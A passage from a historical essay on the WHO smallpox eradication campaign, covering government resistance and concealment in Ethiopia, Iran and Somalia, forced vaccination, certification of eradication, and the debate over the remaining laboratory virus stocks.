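India is unlikely to have had more smallpox in 1974 than in 1967, although the official figures suggest it did. Even if the 84,902 cases India reported in 1967 were as many as one in twenty of the total, it had about 1.7 million that year. The 1974 searches would have had to miss roughly eight cases in nine for that year's epidemic to be as large. The official history dates the accelerating decline to June 1974, when the monsoon season was also beginning to reduce transmission.

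### Who did the work

At the end of 1967, WHO had fewer than 30 smallpox staff worldwide. Few of the available epidemiologists had seen a case, so recruits learned to recognise the disease after they arrived. WHO required smallpox staff to spend at least a third of their time in the field, partly to identify those unwilling to leave the office.

Governments and universities supplied many of the experts. The CDC trained and sent Americans, Soviet doctors served in Geneva, and Francis Grant of Ghana's health ministry worked as a consultant in Burma. Two American professors joined the Geneva unit on sabbatical. In Ethiopia, most surveillance teams paired an Ethiopian health worker with a foreign volunteer. Jason Weisfeld from the CDC and Karel Markvart from Czechoslovakia led the team that confirmed the last natural case in Somalia.

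Local workers far outnumbered these experts. National governments usually moved vaccinators from other health programmes and paid their salaries, while foreign aid covered equipment and much of the travel. After 1973, the last endemic countries needed thousands of temporary workers, and foreign donors paid their wages. In Ethiopia and Somalia, local people who knew the area, even those who could not read, made better searchers than educated workers from the cities.

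A few outsiders could make a large difference because they changed how everyone else worked. In many endemic countries, supervisors stayed in their offices and judged campaigns by written reports. WHO staff brought transport, visited villages and insisted on independent checks. The official history credits much of the progress between 1967 and 1973 to this kind of quality control, which had been rare in most endemic countries.

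It was written by people who had led the programme and had reason to value their own contribution. But the results in India support their view that checking was important. Without the separate surveillance teams, staff would have believed that the programme's first search had reached 90 percent of villages.

Foreign help contributed more to elimination in some countries than in others. China and several other countries eliminated smallpox before the Intensified Programme began, and Brazil made its own vaccine. Western and central Africa depended far more on foreign help, chiefly from the United States. The CDC calls international leadership vital but says eradication would have been impossible without the commitment of national and local governments.

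Foreign and domestic contributions are hardest to separate in India. Indians made up nearly all of the workforce, and Rao had shown that containment worked in Tamil Nadu five years before the northern states adopted it. WHO staff helped to design the national searches, and foreign epidemiologists led many of the surveillance teams. Outside help therefore probably brought the end of smallpox forward, but the Indian government also gave the campaign much higher priority in 1973. Without that decision, the foreign staff would not have had 120,000 searchers to train.

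## Reluctant governments, concealed outbreaks, wars and people who refused vaccination

Some governments gave smallpox less priority than India's did from 1973. Ethiopia's government refused to discuss the disease for almost three years, and the governments of Iran and Somalia hid cases. In several countries, war cut health workers off from places where the virus might be spreading.

### Ethiopia's refusal

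In 1967 Ethiopian officials told WHO they were not interested in a smallpox programme. They already had a malaria campaign with 8,000 workers and a budget of more than $8 million a year, mostly foreign money, and assumed that a second eradication programme would cost as much. *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, a chapter of the official history, gives another reason. The malaria campaign's American adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart had persuaded the health minister that smallpox work would ruin the malaria campaign, and had advised him not even to receive WHO's smallpox staff.

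Part of the resistance therefore came from Americans, although their president had endorsed smallpox eradication in 1965. WHO raised the problem with Ethiopian officials at the Assembly and with American officials in Washington, without success. It then briefed George Lythcott, an adviser to the American programme in western and central Africa, so that he could talk informally to Ethiopian officials during a visit to Addis Ababa. American officials cancelled his trip without explanation.

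In October 1969 a subordinate agreed to a WHO visit while the minister was abroad. Donald Henderson and Ehsan Shafa, WHO's regional smallpox adviser, flew in at once. When the minister returned, he was displeased to find them there but gave them two weeks to write a plan. Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian doctor who ran the Imperial Guard's hospital, showed the plan to his friend Emperor Haile Selassie, who ordered the minister to support it.

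Ethiopia thus joined because its own ruler ordered it to. Joining also cost the government little. It paid for offices and for the salaries of health workers moved from other programmes, while WHO paid for transport, equipment and field allowances. By the end of 1979 WHO had spent $13.5 million in Ethiopia and other donors $1.4 million. The Ethiopian government had spent $1.4 million, about 8 percent of the total and far below the share that endemic countries paid overall. WHO and the other donors helped Ethiopia roughly as the nine countries helped the tenth in the worked example, but their payments did not depend on results.

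Some officials were unhelpful despite the emperor's order. When the smallpox staff asked to borrow vehicles from the malaria campaign's reserve, someone moved the vehicles from their depot to a remote desert area, and the campaign replied that all of them were in use.

Evidence of smallpox had more effect. Ethiopia had reported 722 cases in 1970, but in the first half of 1971 just 39 field workers recorded 13,447. In March 1971 Kenya discovered an outbreak of 46 cases that an Ethiopian cattle herder had started. The case numbers and the neighbours' concern alarmed the Ethiopian government, and it gave the programme somewhat more support.

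### Revolution and armed groups

Soldiers deposed the emperor in 1974, but the programme survived without his support. The new government sent 60,000 students into the villages to teach reading and let some of them search for smallpox. In 1975 it agreed to declare the programme a top priority. But by then fighting had closed large areas to the teams, and the remaining American and Austrian volunteers left because their embassies thought the countryside too dangerous.

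Armed groups differed in how they treated health workers. In Eritrea, where rebels were fighting for independence, the health worker Tadesse Fissehaye explained the programme to them and could usually travel throughout the province. Eritrea's last endemic case occurred in December 1972. In the Ogaden, a desert region, Somali guerrillas who wanted to separate it from Ethiopia once warned a smallpox team to leave a town before they attacked it. Other groups kidnapped staff and killed two Ethiopian vaccinators.

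WHO could not protect its people by force, so it relied on negotiation and the programme's reputation. In June 1977 guerrillas in the Ogaden captured Claudio do Amaral, a Brazilian epidemiologist, and his team. A senior commander already knew the names of WHO's epidemiologists and where they were stationed. WHO's Director-General asked Somalia's health minister for help, and the guerrillas handed the team over to Somali authorities eight days after the capture.

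Neighbouring governments also helped, because infected Ethiopians kept bringing smallpox to their countries. Early in 1974 the French territory that is now Djibouti sent 46 people, 20 vehicles and three helicopters to search and vaccinate up to 300 kilometres inside Ethiopia. Sudanese and Kenyan teams also worked across the border, and Ethiopia consented to all these operations.

Ethiopia received more money only after Asia was nearly free of smallpox, because WHO gave priority to the deadlier form of the disease in Asia. WHO's spending in Ethiopia rose from about $540,000 in 1973 to $4.1 million in 1976. The extra money paid for local searchers and more helicopters. In the mountainous province of Gojam, armed guards accompanied the teams. Ethiopia's last known patient fell ill on 9 August 1976.

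### War in Nigeria and Bangladesh

War began in eastern Nigeria in 1967, after the region seceded as Biafra. Health workers had apparently stopped smallpox there before the fighting started, so the war closed off an area where much of the work was already done. The campaign continued elsewhere in Nigeria, which had its last cases in 1970, a few months after the war ended. At least 10 of the 17 or more known importations into smallpox-free countries of western Africa after 1966 came from Nigeria.

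According to Manela, the programme survived conflicts in places including Nigeria, Bengal and the Horn of Africa, and often negotiated with both governments and rebels for access to war zones. But the timing of the Nigerian war was also fortunate.

Bangladesh was less lucky. It had been free of smallpox as East Pakistan, but during its war of independence in 1971 millions of people fled to India, where the virus was still spreading, and returning refugees brought it back early in 1972. The new government was willing to fight smallpox but lacked the means, and a UN relief operation passed on supplies and equipment from donor governments. Famine and refugee movements contributed to further large epidemics early in 1975. More foreign staff and Scandinavian money arrived, and transmission ended that October.

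### Why Iran concealed its cases

Iran eliminated smallpox in 1963, but the virus returned from Afghanistan late in 1970. The government reported only 31 cases in 1971 and 1972, far fewer than occurred. The epidemic spread to Iraq, which also suppressed reports, and then to Syria and Yugoslavia. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, WHO mistakenly treated Iran and Iraq as non-endemic during this period.

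Governments in the region had an economic motive for secrecy as well as national pride. When cholera reappeared there in the 1960s, some countries banned imports from infected areas, and governments learned from the economic damage that honest reporting could be expensive.

WHO tried to make reporting less damaging to a government's reputation. When better surveillance raised a country's case count, WHO congratulated the government. If a visitor or foreign official reported a rumour, WHO asked the government to investigate. The epidemic still crossed three borders, but national health services stopped it in 1972.

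### Somalia's hidden epidemic

Smallpox had stopped spreading in Somalia by about 1962. Between October 1972 and February 1976 the government reported 38 imported cases and only four further infections. WHO staff in Geneva doubted these figures. Somalia had few people searching for smallpox, yet it said it had detected 20 of 30 cases within three days of the rash appearing, a stage at which even experienced doctors found the disease hard to recognise. Some reports also reached Geneva through an embassy in Mogadishu before the government sent its own.

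The virus became endemic in Somalia again in 1976. According to *Somalia and Djibouti*, another chapter of the official history, Somali staff and WHO's smallpox adviser there knew this. The Somali staff hoped to contain the disease without publicity. They had long criticised Ethiopia's programme, the two countries were close to war over the Ogaden, and Somalia would now replace Ethiopia as the last infected country.

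Concealment became harder that September, when cases appeared in the capital. Henderson had also written that WHO hoped to announce in late October that no known smallpox remained. Then Somali border police detained Bert van Ramshorst, a WHO adviser in Ethiopia, and his account of the programme there impressed Somalia's health minister. If Ethiopia really had eliminated smallpox, an outbreak discovered in Somalia after WHO's announcement would be deeply embarrassing. Somalia sent specimens from two patients for testing.

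The admission was only partial. The first five patients said they came from Ethiopia, where more than 160 people then searched for six months without finding the supposed source. The Mogadishu hospital put smallpox patients in two sections and reported only those in one. Its official total for 1976 was 34, but a register that became available in 1978 listed more than 500. The Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization* (1976), a citation for a medical award, called the near-completion of eradication a "historic milestone".

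WHO wanted to search the rest of southern Somalia and offered $350,000, but the minister demanded $2 million before any search could begin, which was more than WHO had available for smallpox. Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet Assistant Director-General, visited Mogadishu in December and got access to the hospital and permission to investigate throughout the city. In January 1977 WHO's leaders met privately with the Somali member of its Executive Board, who agreed to a national search on WHO's original financial terms. The government asked the searchers not to document earlier outbreaks, which spared it some embarrassment but made the source of later cases harder to trace.

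The search began in March and soon found smallpox across the south. People in the villages still hid cases. In one village, the Sudanese health worker Abdul Gadir El Sid saw fresh scars, but everyone he asked denied there was smallpox, so he deliberately drove his vehicle into deep mud. Four of the people who came to pull it out had smallpox.

By May the epidemic threatened to spread further through the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. The UN's disaster relief office was willing to appeal for aid if Somalia formally declared a disaster, which it did on 18 May. The appeal raised about $460,000, and Canada, Sweden and Britain flew in vehicles and supplies. By mid-June more than 3,000 Somali staff were at work.

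Somalia recorded 3,229 cases in 1977, the last on 26 October. WHO spent $2.2 million there that year, more than the minister had demanded for the search. The official history concludes that the epidemic "could and should have been prevented", and blames both WHO's inattention and Somalia's secrecy.

### Countries outside WHO

The People's Republic of China did not take up China's seat in WHO until 1972, long after its own health services had eliminated smallpox. Southern Rhodesia's white minority government had declared independence from Britain without international recognition. The country stopped transmission in 1970, and South Africa followed in 1971.

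These governments did not need WHO's permission or encouragement to vaccinate, because elimination protected their own people. Most of southern Africa had better health services than the rest of the continent, and the territories there with endemic smallpox reported only 262 cases in 1967.

A country's absence from WHO mattered more for information and coordination. Smallpox spread from South Africa to Botswana in 1971 and remained there until 1973. China was slow to show that it had eliminated the disease. *The Completion of Global Certification* names China and the Horn of Africa as the last regions to provide the detailed information WHO needed.

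### What WHO used instead of commands

WHO usually began by agreeing a plan of operations with a government. In Yemen's 1968 plan, for example, WHO offered a medical officer, vaccine, vehicles and field allowances, and the government promised 53 vaccinators and 20 other workers. If an agreement was not enough, WHO had several other ways to secure or encourage cooperation.

| Instrument | Purpose | Limitation |
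|---|---|---|
| Country agreements | Settled what WHO and the government would each provide | Yemen vaccinated only about half the planned 4 million people |
| Payment of local costs | Covered petrol, repairs and allowances | Somalia tried to obtain a much larger sum |
| Published case counts | Showed ministers and neighbours the size of the problem | Fear of publicity encouraged concealment |
| Pressure at the Assembly | Made slow progress embarrassing | Talks there did not move Ethiopia |
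| Embassies | Pressed officials and passed on news of hidden cases | Reports from Mogadishu stopped during 1976 |
| Rewards for reporting cases | Gave the public a reason to reveal outbreaks | Somalia rejected the idea until 1977 |
| Bargains with local leaders and rebels | Opened areas beyond government control | Some armed groups still attacked staff |

WHO could threaten governments with little besides publicity, which worked best on those that had already admitted having smallpox. In Ethiopia, high case counts brought more support. In Somalia, officials first hid cases because they feared their country would become known as the last one infected, then admitted a few when they risked being exposed.

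Some failures did no harm. Yemen's vaccination campaign deteriorated after little more than a year, but the country's last known cases had occurred just before the campaign began. An earlier epidemic and the traditional practice of inoculating people with smallpox itself had probably left too few susceptible people for the virus to survive. Eradication required the virus to disappear from every country, which was slightly less demanding than having every government run a good programme.

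### Force against individuals

WHO could not compel governments to act, but people working for it sometimes vaccinated villagers by force. Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor in India's programme, described leading a team that broke into a tribal leader's home in southern Bihar in the middle of the night. The man believed he had a religious duty to resist. Manela recounts that the team subdued and vaccinated him after a violent struggle.

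The historian Paul Greenough found that in similar episodes in South Asia from 1973 to 1975, American epidemiologists working under WHO intimidated local health officials and used coercion to contain outbreaks. These methods worked in the short term but angered health workers and the public. Greenough suggests that they may also have made people more suspicious of later vaccination campaigns.

Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* describes a 1975 incident in Bihar in which police accompanied health officials to a tribal person's house. It says forced vaccination was uncommon, both worldwide and in South Asia, but quotes the historian Randall Packard's criticism that aid workers tended to feel "empowered to do whatever it takes" and to disregard local laws and customs.

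Manela likewise calls physical force atypical. Vaccinators more often used persistent argument, payment, or social and legal pressure. A 1974 Indian training manual described resistance as "usually relative rather than absolute", but told staff to notify higher authorities about anyone who still refused. A count of forced vaccinations would leave out people who gave in to such pressure, so the rarity of physical force does not show that everyone else consented freely.

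Distrust of government, as well as religion and ignorance, led people to refuse vaccination. A study in Dahomey (now Benin) and Togo found that traditional beliefs about smallpox did not predict resistance well. People in isolated areas often associated visiting officials with taxes or conscription. In India, the government's family planning campaign, which used coercion during the same years, gave people another reason for distrust. In California Healthline's *Bodies Remember*, the historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya explains that "People's bodies still remember what was done to them".

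The ethical case for compulsion is that one person who refused vaccination during an outbreak could infect neighbours and keep the disease spreading, and smallpox was far deadlier than the vaccine. But people vaccinated by force bore the vaccine's risks, and villagers could do little to hold foreign doctors to account. Compulsion was hardest to justify where a less intrusive method would have worked.

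Experience in Ethiopia and Somalia suggests that such methods often existed. Ethiopian teams spent weeks persuading some villages, vaccinated people on the wrist if they preferred, and supplied other medicines first where people asked for them. Somalia at first sent patients to isolation camps up to 100 kilometres from home, which led families to hide them. Staff then began isolating many nomads near their own camps and paid them to stay there. Some of the remaining isolation camps gave patients new clothes when they left, and cooperation improved.

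Ali Maow Maalin, the last person to catch smallpox naturally, was afraid of the isolation camp. He suspected he had the disease but told no one in authority, and a nurse reported him the next day.

### Did national governments do the compelling?

One explanation for the programme's success without a world government is that national governments could already compel cooperation. In Ethiopia, the emperor overruled the health minister. After Maalin fell ill in the Somali port of Merca, police guarded the hospital and helped set up checkpoints where staff could stop and vaccinate anyone entering or leaving. Teams vaccinated 54,777 people in two weeks. WHO could not have ordered these measures itself, but it could persuade national governments to do so.

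The main objection is that most people cooperated. Manela found no broad anti-vaccination movement anywhere the programme operated, although such movements had been common in Europe and North America. Many communities in southern Ethiopia wanted vaccine so much that they reported false outbreaks to get a vaccination team to visit. In rebel areas, the government often could not compel anyone, and health workers depended on the consent of residents and fighters.

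State authority mattered mainly because governments could assign workers, open roads and make smallpox a priority, and less because they could force people to be vaccinated. William Foege, quoted by the Milbank Memorial Fund (2026), concludes that "coordinated action of a group of dedicated people" can overcome plagues, conflict and "disastrous governments", but this gives too little weight to the governments that employed most of those people.

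Somalia could use police in Merca, but fighting and hostile residents kept search teams out of Ethiopia's Blue Nile gorge for much of 1974 and 1975. When teams could travel widely there in 1977, they found that transmission had stopped even though few people had been vaccinated.

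## Proving that smallpox was gone and controlling the remaining virus

The teams that travelled through the Blue Nile gorge in 1977 could tell that smallpox had gone because the disease left visible traces, which virus stored in a laboratory freezer did not. WHO therefore defined eradication as the end of illness caused by the virus, without requiring the destruction of every sample. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the official history, calls the end of transmission "a practical and verifiable goal" and the destruction of every stock "impracticable and unenforceable".

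### How searchers could tell that transmission had stopped

Because smallpox had no animal host and no silent carriers, searchers only had to look for people with the rash. That would not work for tuberculosis, which can infect a person for years without causing symptoms.

Scars also gave evidence of past cases. About 70 percent of people who survived the severe Asian form had permanent pockmarks on the face. In western Africa, teams examined children up to the age of 15. Some of the older children had lived through the smallpox years and should have had scars, so a team that found none had probably searched badly. The age of the youngest scarred child showed roughly when transmission had ended, and most villagers remembered exactly when a child had been ill.

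Scars were of little use where only mild smallpox had occurred. In Somalia, 7 percent of patients had five or more facial pockmarks a year after they recovered. Health workers there and in Ethiopia collected specimens from people with chickenpox, the disease most easily confused with mild smallpox. A reporting system that found many chickenpox cases would probably have found smallpox too, and laboratory tests could reveal misdiagnosed cases. The laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested more than 4,000 specimens in 1978 and again in 1979. They found no smallpox virus in any specimen taken after October 1977.

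### The two-year rule

WHO required at least two years of active searching after a country's last known case. Its experts chose this period in 1967 without much discussion, and the official history admits that it was arbitrary. Simple arithmetic suggests that it was long enough. A single chain of infection would have produced at least 50 to 100 cases in that time. If health workers had a chance d of detecting each case, independently of the others, the chance that they would miss all n cases was

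(1 − d)^n

Even if they detected only one case in ten, the chance of missing 50 in a row was about half of one percent.

The chances of detecting each case were not independent, however, when all the cases occurred in a place that no health worker visited. Malawi reported its last case in December 1969. In 1972 Ziaul Islam, a WHO epidemiologist, found 48 people with pockmarks in a remote southern area who had caught smallpox between April 1970 and February 1971. The disease had spread unnoticed for up to 14 months, according to *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*. The official history's general account of certification mentions only gaps of 10 to 34 weeks, in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, and says none came close to two years, though Malawi's gap was more than half that long.

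A later survey in the same area found three people who might have had smallpox as late as September 1972. Investigators eventually decided that the villagers had probably given the wrong year. An international commission certified Malawi free of smallpox in March 1978 because even the latest possible date was more than five years in the past. A visit exactly two years after the last reported case would have left a much smaller margin of safety.

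### Rewards and rumours

Indonesia was the first country to offer a reward for reporting smallpox, after staff discovered that local officials were hiding cases for fear of punishment. Officials in parts of India also hid cases, because superiors treated a reported case as proof that the local health officer had vaccinated carelessly, and often transferred the officer. Once the government offered money for reports, junior staff bypassed officers who concealed cases.

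In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a case of smallpox that was caught from another person and that a laboratory could confirm. Reports came from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms and nobody collected the reward.

The reward also let WHO check its own searches. Teams asked villagers whether they knew of the reward and how large it was. Because the amount had risen several times, WHO could tell from the answers whether publicity had reached a village and how recently.

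WHO investigated rumours from any source. In 1971 an American epidemiologist noticed smallpox patients in a television news film about a refugee camp in West Bengal. Neither the government nor WHO had known of the outbreak. From 1980 to 1986, after the declaration of eradication, WHO headquarters received another 131 rumours. *Post-Eradication Operations* reports that most were chickenpox, measles, other skin diseases or mistakes in the news.

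### Commissions of outsiders

A government that wanted certification first wrote a detailed report on its campaign and its searches. WHO then sent a commission of foreign experts to decide whether the searchers would have found smallpox if it had still been there. WHO's smallpox staff wanted the commissions to be independent of both the government and themselves, since each had an interest in success.

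The first commission, for South America in 1973, fell short of this standard. Brazil insisted that its own Secretary of Public Health chair it, and several members had worked on the region's campaign. The commission examined the records superficially and then recommended that the continent continue routine vaccination.

WHO corrected most of these faults in Indonesia a year later. It asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because an undetected outbreak in Indonesia would threaten them most. One nominee had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought the disease was almost certainly present in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's staff welcomed their doubts, since sceptics who changed their minds would be more persuasive. A senior Indonesian health official invited the members to "go anywhere, with anyone", and the government kept that promise.

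Commissioners could spare only three or four weeks, too little time to search a country themselves, so they checked records, chose villages and clinics to visit, and carried out small surveys of their own. They could either certify the country or list what it still had to do. Altogether 76 experts from 48 countries served on these commissions.

Early in 1978 WHO appointed a Global Commission, chaired by the Australian virologist Frank Fenner, to judge whether smallpox was gone worldwide. The commission required special evidence from 79 countries. For the other 121 countries and territories, it accepted a signed statement that no smallpox had occurred for at least two years. International commissions certified 63 of the 79 as free of smallpox, and the Global Commission assessed the remaining 16 using expert visits or detailed reports.

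The Global Commission was not wholly independent of the programme. Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign until 1977, was a member, and Isao Arita, his successor at WHO, was its secretary. The best confirmation of the Commission's finding is that there has been no naturally spread case in the decades since.

### Countries that WHO could not easily inspect

South Africa, Namibia and Southern Rhodesia were outside the World Health Assembly. WHO expected that sending full commissions there would be slow or impossible, so it asked their authorities to admit individual experts instead. South Africa agreed within ten days. Fenner spent about a month in South Africa and Namibia early in 1978, and officials drove him more than 3,000 kilometres to see the areas he considered most vulnerable. Two WHO consultants toured Southern Rhodesia during its civil war.

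South Africa was slower to provide evidence. In December 1978 the Global Commission postponed the country's certification because it had no laboratory results from chickenpox patients there. South Africa eventually supplied 127 specimens, none of which contained smallpox virus, and the Commission approved certification in April 1979. Even a government with little connection to WHO had a reason to cooperate, since the world could not be certified free of smallpox until every country was.

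The last two countries to be certified were China and Democratic Kampuchea, now Cambodia. A WHO team visited China in 1979, and the Global Commission approved both countries on 9 December. In 1984 China disclosed that traditional practitioners had caused outbreaks in the mid-1960s by inoculating people with the smallpox virus itself, several years after WHO believed the country had eliminated the disease. These outbreaks had ended long before 1979, so the Commission's conclusion was still right, but it had certified the world's most populous country without knowing about them.

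### From 76 laboratories to two

Once smallpox stopped spreading between people, laboratories were the main remaining danger. Between 1975 and 1977 WHO asked every country about its stocks and identified at least 76 laboratories that held the virus. By the end of 1977, 57 of them had destroyed their samples or sent them elsewhere. At least 14 laboratories still had the virus in July 1978.

In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer, caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham in England, where a laboratory in her building was working with the virus. She died in September. Her mother also caught it but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had escaped from the laboratory, probably through a duct to the floor above, where Parker worked, but nobody has proved the route. A court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

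The outbreak did not reverse eradication, because health workers contained it and Britain had long been free of endemic smallpox. But it led more laboratories to give up the virus. Seven still had it in December 1979 and four at the end of 1981. Britain sent its last samples to Atlanta in 1982.

South Africa held out longest against giving up its stock of the virus. Its government had refused Fenner's request to destroy or transfer the stock, fearing that a politically isolated country would be unable to diagnose a suspected case. Keith Dumbell, a British virologist, then supplied harmless copies of fragments of the virus's DNA, which could be used for diagnosis instead. South Africa destroyed its samples in his presence in December 1983. From 1984, only the American and Soviet laboratories that had tested specimens for the programme officially held the virus.

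Most of the 76 laboratories had little reason to keep their samples, but WHO relied on them to know what they had, so a government could report honestly and still be wrong. In 2014, workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a government laboratory in Maryland. The vials had been there during WHO's survey and for three decades after the United States had supposedly gathered its whole stock in Atlanta. Tests showed that virus in two of them could still grow. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) raises the possibility that other unknown samples exist.

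### The Soviet smallpox weapon

The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication and given most of the donated vaccine, concealed smallpox work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its secret biological weapons organisation, moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the Soviet military had stockpiled smallpox virus by the tonne and continued to develop it as a weapon after 1980.

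Some of the evidence comes from a 1971 outbreak at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people fell ill and three died, and the Soviet government did not tell WHO. The first patient had been on a research ship that sailed near an island where the military tested biological weapons. Soviet investigators suggested at the time that she had caught the disease in a port. In 2001, however, Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister who had attended the Global Commission's final meeting in 1979, told a Russian newspaper that a weapons test had infected her.

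Neither man is an ideal witness. Alibek built a career in the United States on his knowledge of the programme. Burgasov had defended a false official explanation of another accident, the 1979 release of anthrax from a military site at Sverdlovsk. But Burgasov gained nothing obvious by admitting the smallpox test, and his statement fits the ship's route. President Boris Yeltsin also acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet weapons programme had continued in breach of international law. There is therefore good evidence that the Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon, though the quantities Alibek gives are less certain.

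The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no procedure for checking whether members comply, so the Soviet Union, which had joined, could break it without much risk of exposure. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

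### Why eradication made the weapon more valuable

In 1979, 103 countries still vaccinated their populations against smallpox. A year later 52 did, and none did after 1984. Ending vaccination was a benefit of eradication, but it also meant that the number of people without immunity grew with every birth.

At an R0 of 5, each smallpox case leads to five more where nobody is immune, until vaccination or isolation slows the spread, compared with only one more where 80 percent of people are immune. An attacker that had kept the virus and vaccinated its own soldiers would have had an advantage over a country that had stopped vaccinating. Several governments kept vaccinating their troops after 1980, although WHO advised them that there was no scientific reason to do so.

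In 1986 WHO had enough vaccine in Switzerland for about 300 million people, and storing and testing it cost only $24,000 a year. Its expert committee nevertheless concluded that the world no longer needed the reserve, a decision it made before the first defector from the Soviet weapons programme reached the West in 1989.

Smallpox also has drawbacks as a weapon. It spreads slowly, vaccination soon after exposure can protect people, and an epidemic could spread back to the attacker's own population. In the 1990s Lev Sandakhchiev wrote in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that there were many technical reasons to give smallpox a very low priority as a threat. But he directed Vector, the Siberian institute to which Russia moved its official stock of the virus, and which Alibek identified as a centre of Soviet smallpox weapons research. The Soviet military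 evidently did not consider the drawbacks of smallpox decisive.

### Destroying or keeping the last stocks

WHO's expert committee recommended in 1986 that the two remaining laboratories destroy their virus. It considered research on live virus no longer justified, because scientists had copied DNA from five strains and could use it for diagnosis and as a historical record. The Assembly has postponed destruction ever since.

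| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destruction, after target dates in 1993 and 1995 had passed. |
| 1999 | It allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, as a WHO report of December 2001 records. |
| 2002 | It extended the period for further research, without a fixed end date. |
| 2007 | It asked for a major review of the research in 2010, according to a 2019 report by WHO's Director-General. |
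| 2011 | It put off the decision for three years. |
| 2014 | It again failed to agree on a date. |

Supporters of destruction argue that the stocks create a risk of accident or theft for little benefit. Scientists know the virus's full genetic sequence, and manufacturers make the vaccine from a different virus. An expert review that WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The People's Health Movement later complained to WHO's Executive Board, in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, that research projects using the virus were increasing when they should have been declining towards zero.

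Those who want to keep the virus reply that researchers need it to test new vaccines, drugs and diagnostic methods, in case smallpox returns from a hidden stock. Sandakhchiev added that destroying samples in civilian laboratories would not settle doubts about secret military work. According to a WHO report to the 2024 Assembly, many countries have since used countermeasures developed for smallpox in outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. Smallpox research can therefore have other uses, but this does not show that further work requires the live virus.

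A hidden stock of the virus would weaken the arguments both for destroying the official samples and for keeping them. Destroying them would not remove the danger from the hidden stock, and keeping them would help only if researchers could still learn something from them that they could not learn from related viruses and genetic data. The 2010 review suggests that there is little left to learn, but the risk of an accident will last as long as the laboratories hold the virus.

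Scientific judgement explains only part of the delay in destroying the virus stocks. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported that the United States and Russia led the campaign to keep the stocks in 2011, while Iran led a group of countries that wanted them destroyed. The United States had asked for a five-year delay and got three years. Before the 2014 Assembly, The Independent reported that the conflict over Ukraine was likely to increase doubts about whether either power would destroy all of its stocks.

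Ending transmission was a weakest-link task, since it required success in every country, but states wanted it done. A country that eliminated smallpox protected its own people, and visitors could see whether it had succeeded. Giving up the remaining virus is a mutual-restraint good, because each of the two governments that hold it may gain by keeping its stock while asking the other to destroy its own. If both would prefer a world without the virus but neither wants to be the only one without it, each would destroy its stock if it were sure the other had done so. Inspectors could watch both governments burn their declared samples, but they could not show that no vial remained elsewhere.

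In 2018 Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Their work implied that a well-equipped laboratory might one day recreate smallpox even if every existing sample were destroyed. Some see this as a reason to keep the virus for research, while others conclude that there is no longer a need to keep samples that scientists could remake.

### Inspections up to 2026

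Both official stocks still exist. The Assembly's 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect them every two years and publish the results, except for details that could endanger security. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts usually visit after staff have shut down and decontaminated a laboratory for maintenance, so that the experts can enter areas that are normally hard to reach.

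WHO has not always kept to the timetable. Its *Biosafety inspection reports* list no visit to the Russian site between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. The most recent inspection there was in November 2025.

The United States left WHO in January 2026, which made it uncertain whether inspections in Atlanta would continue, but a team examined the American stock there from 27 April to 1 May. WHO (2026) reported nothing requiring immediate correction, but identified areas for improvement and asked for a plan to address them. The United States admitted the inspectors voluntarily, as it had in effect done as a member, since WHO never had the power to force its way into a laboratory. The inspectors assess how safely the two known sites store and handle the virus, and have no mandate to search for it anywhere else.

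## What other eradication campaigns show about the conditions for success

WHO's members have failed for decades to agree on destroying the last smallpox virus, yet the Intensified Programme ended its spread between people in less than eleven years. Seven conditions favoured that part of the work:

1. Each state gains if all take part. The United States had no smallpox, but keeping it out cost $150 million a year.
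2. A cheap tool works even in the least capable state. A villager could learn to use the bifurcated needle in 15 minutes.
3. Outsiders supply the money and skill that some states lack. Ethiopia paid only about 8 percent of the cost of its own programme.
4. Others can see whether a state has succeeded. Scars on children's faces showed roughly when transmission had ended.
5. Rival powers accept a common body and do not lose by each other's contribution. A Soviet dose used in India made Americans slightly safer.
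6. Health workers can reach all territory, by consent, bargaining or national compulsion. In Eritrea, they explained their work to the rebels and could usually travel throughout the province.
7. The task is finite and its result lasts. By 1984 every country had stopped vaccinating its general population.

The smallpox campaign alone cannot show which of these seven conditions mattered, because it met all of them. The campaigns against malaria, polio, Guinea worm and the cattle disease rinderpest met different combinations.

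### Malaria, 1955–1969

In 1955, under Brock Chisholm's successor, Marcolino Candau, WHO began a global campaign to eradicate malaria. Teams sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT, so that mosquitoes resting there after a bite would die before they could infect anyone else. If transmission stopped for about three years, most infected people would lose their parasites and the spraying could end. The teams had to finish before mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and they had to return to nearly every house once or twice a year, whereas a smallpox vaccination protected a person for at least five years.

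Governments and donors spent more than $2 billion on malaria eradication, nearly seven times the cost of smallpox eradication, and the gap is wider after adjusting for inflation. The United States led the effort and provided much of the international money. Malaria disappeared from southern Europe and several islands, but it returned in other countries that had nearly eliminated it. Sri Lanka recorded 17 cases in 1963 and more than half a million in an epidemic at the end of the decade. Lapsed vigilance was partly to blame, because the country had stopped spraying and insecticide resistance became a serious problem there only after the epidemic began.

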